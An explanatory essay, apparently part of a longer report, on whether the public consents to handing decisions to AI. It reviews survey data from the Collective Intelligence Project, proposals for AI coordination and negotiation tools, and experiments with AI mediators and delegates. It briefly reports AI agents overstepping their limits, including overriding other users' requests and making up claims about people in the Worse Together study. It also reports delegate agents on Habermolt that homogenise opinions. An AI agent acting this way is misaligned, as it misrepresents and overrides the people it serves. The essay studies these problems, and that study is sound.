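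CIP calls Global Dialogues the world's most representative signal of what people want from AI. The claim has some support, because large and careful surveys that cover few countries score below 0.22 on the same combinations. But the index measures only which groups are present, and a 60-year-old farmer who takes part in online studies for money is probably unusual among 60-year-old farmers. In the round that CIP published in August 2026, 67% of participants were under 35. Participants also needed reliable internet access, which excluded people who are offline but can still lose a job or a benefit to an AI system.

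### From answers to tests

CIP's testing platform, Weval, is meant to give these opinions some influence. An evaluation on Weval consists of prompts for a model and criteria for judging its answers. A doctor or a local election monitor can write one without knowing how to program. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, CIP and civil society groups tested models on practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included the local context.

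Political bias is a harder subject because people disagree about what counts as bias. CIP brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives, who identified shared principles about truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria. As an invented example, a criterion might require an answer about gun control to give the best argument on each side. CIP reports over 70% consensus across political groups on what counts as political bias. That could mean that over 70% of each group accepted the definition, or that the groups agreed on over 70% of its parts. The first would be much stronger evidence of bridging.

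Either way, this work is useful because it gives a company that wants an even-handed model a definition that its own staff did not write. But CIP has found that language models used as judges are fragile and prone to bias, so a test that relied on them to apply the criteria could bring back some of the slant it was meant to detect. CIP says its evaluations influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025, but it names no model that a company changed or held back as a result.

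The method has since spread to other contested subjects. In October 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project published lessons from an evaluation of how models handle free expression. It built the evaluation with input from 2,200 people in the US, the UK and India.

### Would people rather have AI than politicians?

*How the World Lives with AI*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reports that 37% of participants think AI could make better decisions than elected representatives, and that 58% trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. *Democracy and AI*, published a month earlier, states that 58% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives, which would suggest that most people would accept a large handoff. That figure is almost certainly a mistake, since Agnew, CIP's research director, also gives 37% for the question about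 decisions, and CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38%.

The 58% probably comes from the fourth round. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants in that round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Even "trust more" is a loose reading of these numbers, because participants rated the two separately. The numbers do imply that at least 30% trusted a chatbot and did not trust officials.

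The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports questions including whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives, and how far people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests. Someone can answer yes to the first out of contempt for the government. Neither question is about handing decisions to AI, and people who rate AI's competence highly have not authorised it to govern.

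CIP also reports that 28% of participants thought an AI system should overrule existing rules or authorities when it concludes that doing so would give a better result. This is closer to approving of handing decisions to AI, but the statement doesn't specify which rules AI would override or who would decide what "better" means. Participants may have pictured cases as different as a self-driving ambulance running a red light and an AI system ignoring a court.

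In its ninth round, published in August 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries more directly what they wanted AI to decide.

| View | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| Would most like an AI to make community decisions on their behalf | 3.7% |
| Would most like another person to do so | 8.4% |
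| Would most like an AI to help them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately | 65.8% |
| AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decides more accurately | 70.6% |

The number of people who think AI could make better decisions is about ten times the number who want it to make their community's decisions. Two-thirds would not let AI make the rules even if it were more accurate, so their objection is not simply that the technology is unreliable. If these answers are evidence about consent at all, they suggest that people do not consent.

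The refusal doesn't cover handing decisions to AI gradually. In the same round, 45.4% chose AI assistance for everyday administrative decisions and 27.2% chose human assistance. Assistance leaves people in charge at first, but it can become the deference that Sorota describes. A public could accept each step and still end up with an outcome that two-thirds of it had ruled out.

### Good behaviour and the decision to deploy

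One objection to CIP's programme is that participants help shape how a model behaves but have no say in whether anyone deploys it. A model could pass all 107 criteria for political neutrality and still replace the staff of a benefits office. Good behaviour might even speed up the replacement, since a ministry will hand more work to a model that people find fair.

CIP's sixth round shows the limits of asking the public only how AI should behave. Around eight in ten participants preferred AI agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes the agents slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a human to step in when it makes an error. CIP passed the findings to a forum that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab convened with Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and others. Both preferences are sensible terms for handing decisions to an agent, and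 if companies adopted them, each user would have more control over what the agent does. But these terms protect the person who delegates, and in the game with 100 players, the other 99 get no say when that person's agent asks for permission.

CIP has also asked about AI's larger effects. In its index report for 2025, 55% of participants expected AI to make good jobs less available and 28% expected the opposite. Companies and governments can at least learn from these answers what people fear, although participants were predicting an outcome and could not choose one.

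Companies can also ignore what the public tells them. CIP's first answer is to recruit "committed audiences", organisations that promise in advance to take public input into account. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute made this promise for CIP's assemblies in 2023 and 2024. It obliges a company to consider the results but leaves it free to reject them, much as Taiwan's agencies could reject a petition.

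CIP also has a more ambitious proposal, which is for governments and AI companies to build public input into decisions about model release, procurement and oversight by 2027, so that democratic legitimacy becomes "a routine requirement of deployment". Procurement looks the most promising of the three, because a government doesn't need a new law to refuse to buy a model that fails a test. CIP has started on this in India, where its Samiksha project has collected more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages to help officials judge which models are safe for public services. A purchasing rule would bind companies that sell to the state, but would do little about a bank that automates its loan decisions.

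As of late 2026, CIP is still a non-profit that depends on cooperation. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Mistral, and its funders include Google.org. OpenAI hosted the event where CIP announced the winners of a competition based on Global Dialogues data. These ties give CIP access that a hostile critic would not have, but also a reason to avoid asking for powers that the companies would refuse to grant, such as a public veto over a release.

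Participants may understand this better than the people who consult them. In the August 2026 round, 48.7% said a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. CIP concludes that technology will not fix the underlying imbalance of power if people's words have no influence.

### When AI shapes the answers

A deeper problem is that the people CIP consults may have got some of their opinions from AI. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would be enough to stop gradual disempowerment. If AI systems come to produce much of a society's culture and argument, people could vote freely on everything and still express preferences they got from those systems.

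CIP's own data give the worry some support. In its index report, 44.5% of participants said they felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to AI, and 4.8% felt less certain. Two-thirds used AI for emotional support at least once a month. These figures are self-reported, and feeling more certain is not the same as changing an opinion. Still, a system that many people trust and confide in is well placed to influence them.

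The cycle from public input to model behaviour and back could make this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people approve of some use of AI, and that a company adjusts its model to match public opinion after every dialogue but always ends up 5 points too favourable. If conversations with the model close a fifth of that gap before the next dialogue, public approval rises by 1 point a round and reaches 50% after ten. This would happen even though every dialogue measured opinion correctly and the company matched it to within 5 points. Removing the model's lean would stop the drift, which is a good argument for the kind of neutrality test that CIP builds. Tracking people who seldom use AI would also help, though a panel of online workers probably includes few of them.

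Opinion on who should decide has so far shown little sign of such a drift. The share of participants who think AI could make better decisions than their representatives was 37% or 38% in 2025 and 36.6% in the round published in August 2026. But each round has only about 1,000 people, so sampling error could hide a change of a few points, and a year is a short time in which to detect a drift.

The same objection could be made to elections, since newspapers, churches and schools have always shaped what voters want, yet few people think this makes elections worthless. AI may also inform people as well as sway them. A study CIP ran with the UK's AI Security Institute found that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. But AI is unusual in that the companies whose power is in question also run the systems people consult about that power. Voters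 face a milder version of this problem when a press baron campaigns against media regulation, and democracies have usually responded with rules on ownership and competition rather than by improving polls.

### Citizens and the United Nations

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. It launched a white paper around the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and published recommendations for the next one at the end of July. The UN meeting, which is separate from CIP's similarly named programme, drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

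An assembly attached to the UN could consider questions that a company has no reason to ask, such as how much of a country's public administration should depend on AI. But it would also share the UN's weaknesses. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* complains that the Geneva meeting largely left out the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance, and that the UN lacks the legal authority to turn such talks into action. Citizens' recommendations would therefore take effect only if national governments wrote them into law, as Taiwan's government did with some of the recommendations from vTaiwan.

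## AI tools for judgement and agreement, and who gains from them

Consultations like Taiwan's and CIP's find out what the public thinks, but someone in power still has to act on it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2026 for tools that would let people reach agreements themselves and hold one another to them. Its researchers think many good deals never happen because finding out what everyone wants takes too long and nobody can check whether the others are keeping their word. AI can read and compare far more than a human negotiator, and a secure system could examine secrets without revealing them. Forethought considers some of these tools close to necessary, because AI developers who cannot coordinate are likely to race even if they would all rather be cautious.

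### Knowing where the handoffs lead

People need to see where they are heading before they can agree to change course. Epistemic tools are AI tools that help people work out what is true and whom to trust. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* outlines five. One would trace claims to their sources, so that a reader who saw a figure for jobs lost to automation could immediately see where it came from and how robust it was. Another would test models for bias, flattery and manipulation, and offer a "pedantic mode" in which a model avoids even ambiguously misleading statements. Forethought hopes that such tools would reward honesty. The Collective Intelligence Project planned a similar set of honesty tests for 2026, with criteria drawn from experts and public deliberation.

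These tools would help most with claims about the past and present. Estimating the combined effect of thousands of handoffs to AI requires a forecast. Software can show who has forecast well before, but nobody has a track record of forecasting this kind of change, because it has never happened.

### Four tools for reaching agreement

Coordination tools are AI tools that help groups find, make and enforce agreements. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* explains how several might work.

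Fast facilitation is for groups of about 3 to 300 people. The system reads the background documents, talks privately with each participant and maps where they agree and disagree. It then circulates a summary and proposes a statement or next step. People approve or complain, and the system revises the proposal until its support is as broad as possible.

In automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate that questions its user and builds a model of what they want. The delegates bargain through a neutral mediator, which can receive confidential information from each side without revealing it to the others, and searches for deals that everyone would welcome. A delegate checks with its user when it is unsure of their view on something important. Forethought concedes that no mediator can remove every incentive to bluff. It adds that the security needed for high-stakes deals doesn't exist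 yet, and that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve a person's real interests over their momentary wishes.

Confidential verification lets one organisation prove something to another without sharing its files. The two jointly hire an AI auditor and give it specific questions. The auditor goes through the first organisation's data and requests anything that seems missing. It then reports to both sides its conclusions and how confident it is that nobody hid or distorted evidence, and deletes the data. The process must be very reliable, so Forethought guesses that legal and financial audits may come before uses like arms control.

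Forethought uses the term "charter tech" for software that analyses governance rules, such as a constitution, a company charter or a treaty. The software models who would hold power under the rules and what incentives they would have. It also forecasts how the rules would work in practice, looks for ways to abuse them and suggests safer versions. A parliament could use it before letting an agency automate its decisions, for example to check whether the appeals procedure would still work once most of the staff had gone.

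### Bargaining over everything

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines delegates bargaining all the time. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could make a private deal that left both better off. In practice, finding everyone affected, settling terms and enforcing them costs too much, so governments use blunt rules instead.

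Krier thinks personal agents could remove most of that cost. If a child has asthma, the family's agent could set a high price for diesel trucks to enter their street, and a delivery company's agent would either pay or choose another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and set a single price for a factory's emissions. For questions of community values, Krier would have the agents give everyone an equal vote, whatever their wealth.

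The same reasoning applies to the game with 100 parties, in which a party that delegates gains 4.9 and the other 99 lose a total of 9.9. The 99 would gain by paying that party any total between 4.9 and 9.9 to abstain. If each paid 0.07, the party would receive 6.93. If all 100 parties made this deal with one another, the payments would cancel out and everyone would finish at 0 instead of −5.

Parties that bargain could also distinguish harmful handoffs from useful ones, which they cannot do by consenting separately. If every party loses only 0.04 from each handoff, the other 99 together lose 3.96, less than the 4.96 that the delegating party gains. They would not pay enough to stop it, so the useful handoff goes ahead.

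The deal works only if people know what they lose when a decision is handed to AI, and pay their share instead of waiting for others to pay. Somebody also has to decide who starts with which rights. If firms have the right to automate, the public must pay them to stop, and people with little money can offer little. Krier accepts this and leaves the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics. Much of the question of consent would therefore have to be settled before the agents began to bargain.

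### Making a promise hold

A party that has promised to abstain still gains 4.9 by breaking its promise. Suppose verification detects 70% of breaches and each detected breach carries a penalty of 8. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so breaking the promise leaves the party 0.7 worse off on average, and it abstains. To deter a breach, the penalty has to exceed 4.9 divided by the chance of detection.

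| Chance of detecting a breach | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24.5 |
| 50% | 9.8 |
| 70% | 7.0 |
| 90% | 5.4 |

The best argument for investing in verification is that good detection allows modest penalties. At a 20% detection rate, the penalty would need to be more than five times the gain, which a small firm might be unable to pay. But even at 70% the margin is thin. If better AI raised the gain from delegating to 6, a penalty of 8 would no longer be enough.

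Someone also has to collect the penalty. The parties could each deposit 8 in advance and let an AI arbitrator release the money, as Forethought suggests for contracts in general. But a contract binds only those who sign it. If 99 parties sign and abstain from delegating, the hundredth can refuse to sign, delegate, gain 4.9 and owe nothing. To prevent this, a government would have to impose the penalty on everyone. If the parties were themselves governments, they would need a treaty with sanctions that the others were willing to apply.

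Krier wants a much leaner state, but he also says that courts must make the truck company pay. He admits that nobody outside the state can enforce a contract against the state itself. He proposes public records and automated auditing, which would make it politically damaging for the state to break a promise. In Taiwan, the government's duty to answer petitions likewise makes it politically damaging to refuse one.

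### The Habermas Machine

AI facilitators have the best experimental support of these tools. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Small groups of British adults privately wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. Members then ranked those statements and criticised the top one, and the system wrote a revised set.

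To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, 439 participants in all, and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. They briefly trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for statements the group preferred. Members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The lead is modest, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative but no better at including the minority's view.

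Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after simply exchanging opinions. The main findings were replicated with a representative British sample. However, participants were agreeing on wording and nobody had to give anything up, so a trade union and a bank negotiating over automation would have far more reason to bluff.

Later work has discussed these tools more than it has tested them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well such tools perform. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus.

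A related experiment suggests that seeking the broadest agreement can produce statements that are hard to act on. For *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users, and compared ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into one statement. The method that best represented the agents scored only about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on the result. Language models did the scoring, so the numbers are rough, but the pattern is plausible. The call for a "fair" regulatory regime in Taiwan's Uber consultation is a similar example.

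### Can a model stand in for a person?

An AI delegate has to predict what its owner would say. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a test of whether models can do this for social groups. The tester describes a group, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and gives the model its members' answers to some earlier questions. The model must then predict the distribution of their answers to a new question, such as whether emotional bonds with chatbots are acceptable. The tester compares the prediction with real answers from Global Dialogues and checks whether the model does equally well for different populations. The project announced the method without reporting any scores.

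In tests on American survey data, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that a model gave nearly the same answers whichever demographic identity it was meant to represent. Replacing the entire identity changed its answers by less than 2% of their error.

According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, Peng and colleagues at Columbia University gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the models with the real people in 19 studies involving 1,784 participants. These "twins" were only slightly more accurate than a generic character. They did better for people with high incomes and more education. They were also more optimistic about technology than the people they represented, which would be a serious bias if they voted on those people's behalf about how much to hand to AI.

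Even if models passed CIP's test, that would not show that they can be trusted as delegates. A model can correctly predict that 70% of a group will approve of something without being able to predict whether its own user is among them.

### One agent for each person, or one for everybody?

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when personal agents have to share something. They ran up to five recent models through 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers merging code before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and people placing a group order or booking. In each scenario, they compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator serving everyone. In the teams discussed below, the agents could message one another.

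| Setting (Claude Opus 5) | Team of personal agents | Single coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Merging code, share of best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. Agents in the teams often overrode other users' requests, and more than half of the runs with the Claude models included invented claims about people. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

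Better rules closed much of the gap. Clearer instructions raised the clinic team to 95.3%, above the coordinator. In the code setting, Opus 5 agents that had the release manager's order of priorities did about as well as a team with a leader. So personal agents can share resources well, but someone had to write the priorities. If the shared resource were a hospital budget, the public would want a say in writing them.

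These results also bear on an economic argument for central control. Friedrich Hayek held that a central planner can never know what millions of people know about their own circumstances, and Krier relies on this to defend bargaining. AI may weaken Hayek's argument, because a central system could collect and process much more of that knowledge. Krier replies that much of it is tacit, and that running one very large model for every task would be too expensive. But the agents he proposes are supposed to turn tacit wishes into machine-readable prices, which a planner could also read.

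A better reason to resist a single coordinator is that a company or ministry running one for a whole society would have many interests of its own, unlike the coordinator in the experiment, which had none.

### When the other side has a better delegate

*Gradual Disempowerment* recommends AI delegates, but its lead author, Jan Kulveit, doubts that they can protect people. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit (2025) points out that if individuals get delegates, companies and states will get them too, and will be able to pay for stronger ones. A rich company can already hire better lawyers than a private citizen can, but both sides still rely on human thinking, so the citizen can sometimes outwit the company. That becomes less likely if the citizen's cheap model faces a company model with far more computing power.

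Kulveit thinks equally capable models would not solve the problem. A company can design its AI systems to share information and pursue one strategy, while delegates loyal to millions of different people first have to agree on a common position. The teams' difficulties in *Worse Together* fit this argument, though that study did not test citizens' agents against a company's.

Krier proposes guaranteeing everyone a basic agent through vouchers, as some countries do with schooling. He expects costs to fall towards zero and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is less convincing for AI, because spending more on computing can buy a better answer to the same problem. Vouchers would set a minimum without making the two sides equal. His instant coalitions are a stronger reply, because residents who bargain together can pool their resources as well as their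 votes.

It is still uncertain how much an advantage in computing power helps in a negotiation. Kulveit's group began experiments on this but had to cut them back almost to nothing for lack of money. He thinks that delegates help at the margin, and that people are better off with them than if only companies and states had them. But he concludes that people also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". Delegates cannot provide that, so the proposal depends on the institution that gradual disempowerment threatens.

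### Cartels and coups

Forethought warns that the same tools could help companies collude against the public or a small group plot a coup. Much of the risk comes from confidentiality, because two companies that can verify a safety agreement without revealing their secrets can verify a price-fixing agreement in the same way. Plotters who now fear informers could use an AI auditor to check one another. A competition authority might even regard a hundred banks as a cartel if they agreed not to delegate decisions to AI.

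Forethought favours coordination tools that protect people more than they help attackers, such as facilitation that everyone can inspect and charter tech that is available to all, rather than speeding up all coordination technology. If only a few people had charter tech, they could use it to find and exploit weaknesses in a constitution. Forethought also argues that careful people should shape these tools early because someone will almost certainly build them anyway, and that the public could use them to organise against a cartel or a coup.

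This reply is weakest on timing. Forethought itself expects businesses to adopt the tools readily because they are profitable, while societies and diplomats may lag behind. Colluders could therefore be well organised before the public is. That strengthens the case for public funding, particularly for a tool that would compare an agency's internal records with its public claims and report mismatches to an oversight body. Forethought suggests such checks might prevent cases like Britain's Post Office scandal, in which a faulty IT system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. The more ambitious versions would probably need legislation, which the agencies concerned might resist.

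### Is a delegate another handoff?

Appointing a delegate means handing over decisions, though people have always left some decisions to lawyers and members of parliament. Consent depends on whether people monitor the delegate and correct it. On Habermolt, most users did not. The site lets users edit anything an agent has written for them and emails them every week about something the agent has done. Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion and whose agents the site hosted, only 8 ever revised one.

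Some of the others may have been satisfied, and behaviour on a low-stakes website is a poor guide to how people would treat an agent that bargained over their pay. But the agents do not seem to have simply repeated their users' views. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words. When a user corrected an agent, the change usually affected its future contributions, but earlier ones stayed the same unless the user went back to each of them. Low and colleagues warn that such agents could distort collective decisions while making participation look broad.

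Opinions varied more when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic, although the comparison included only 33 such cases. Interviews take some of the time a delegate is supposed to save. People who skip them still have the right to overrule their delegates but are less likely to know when they should.
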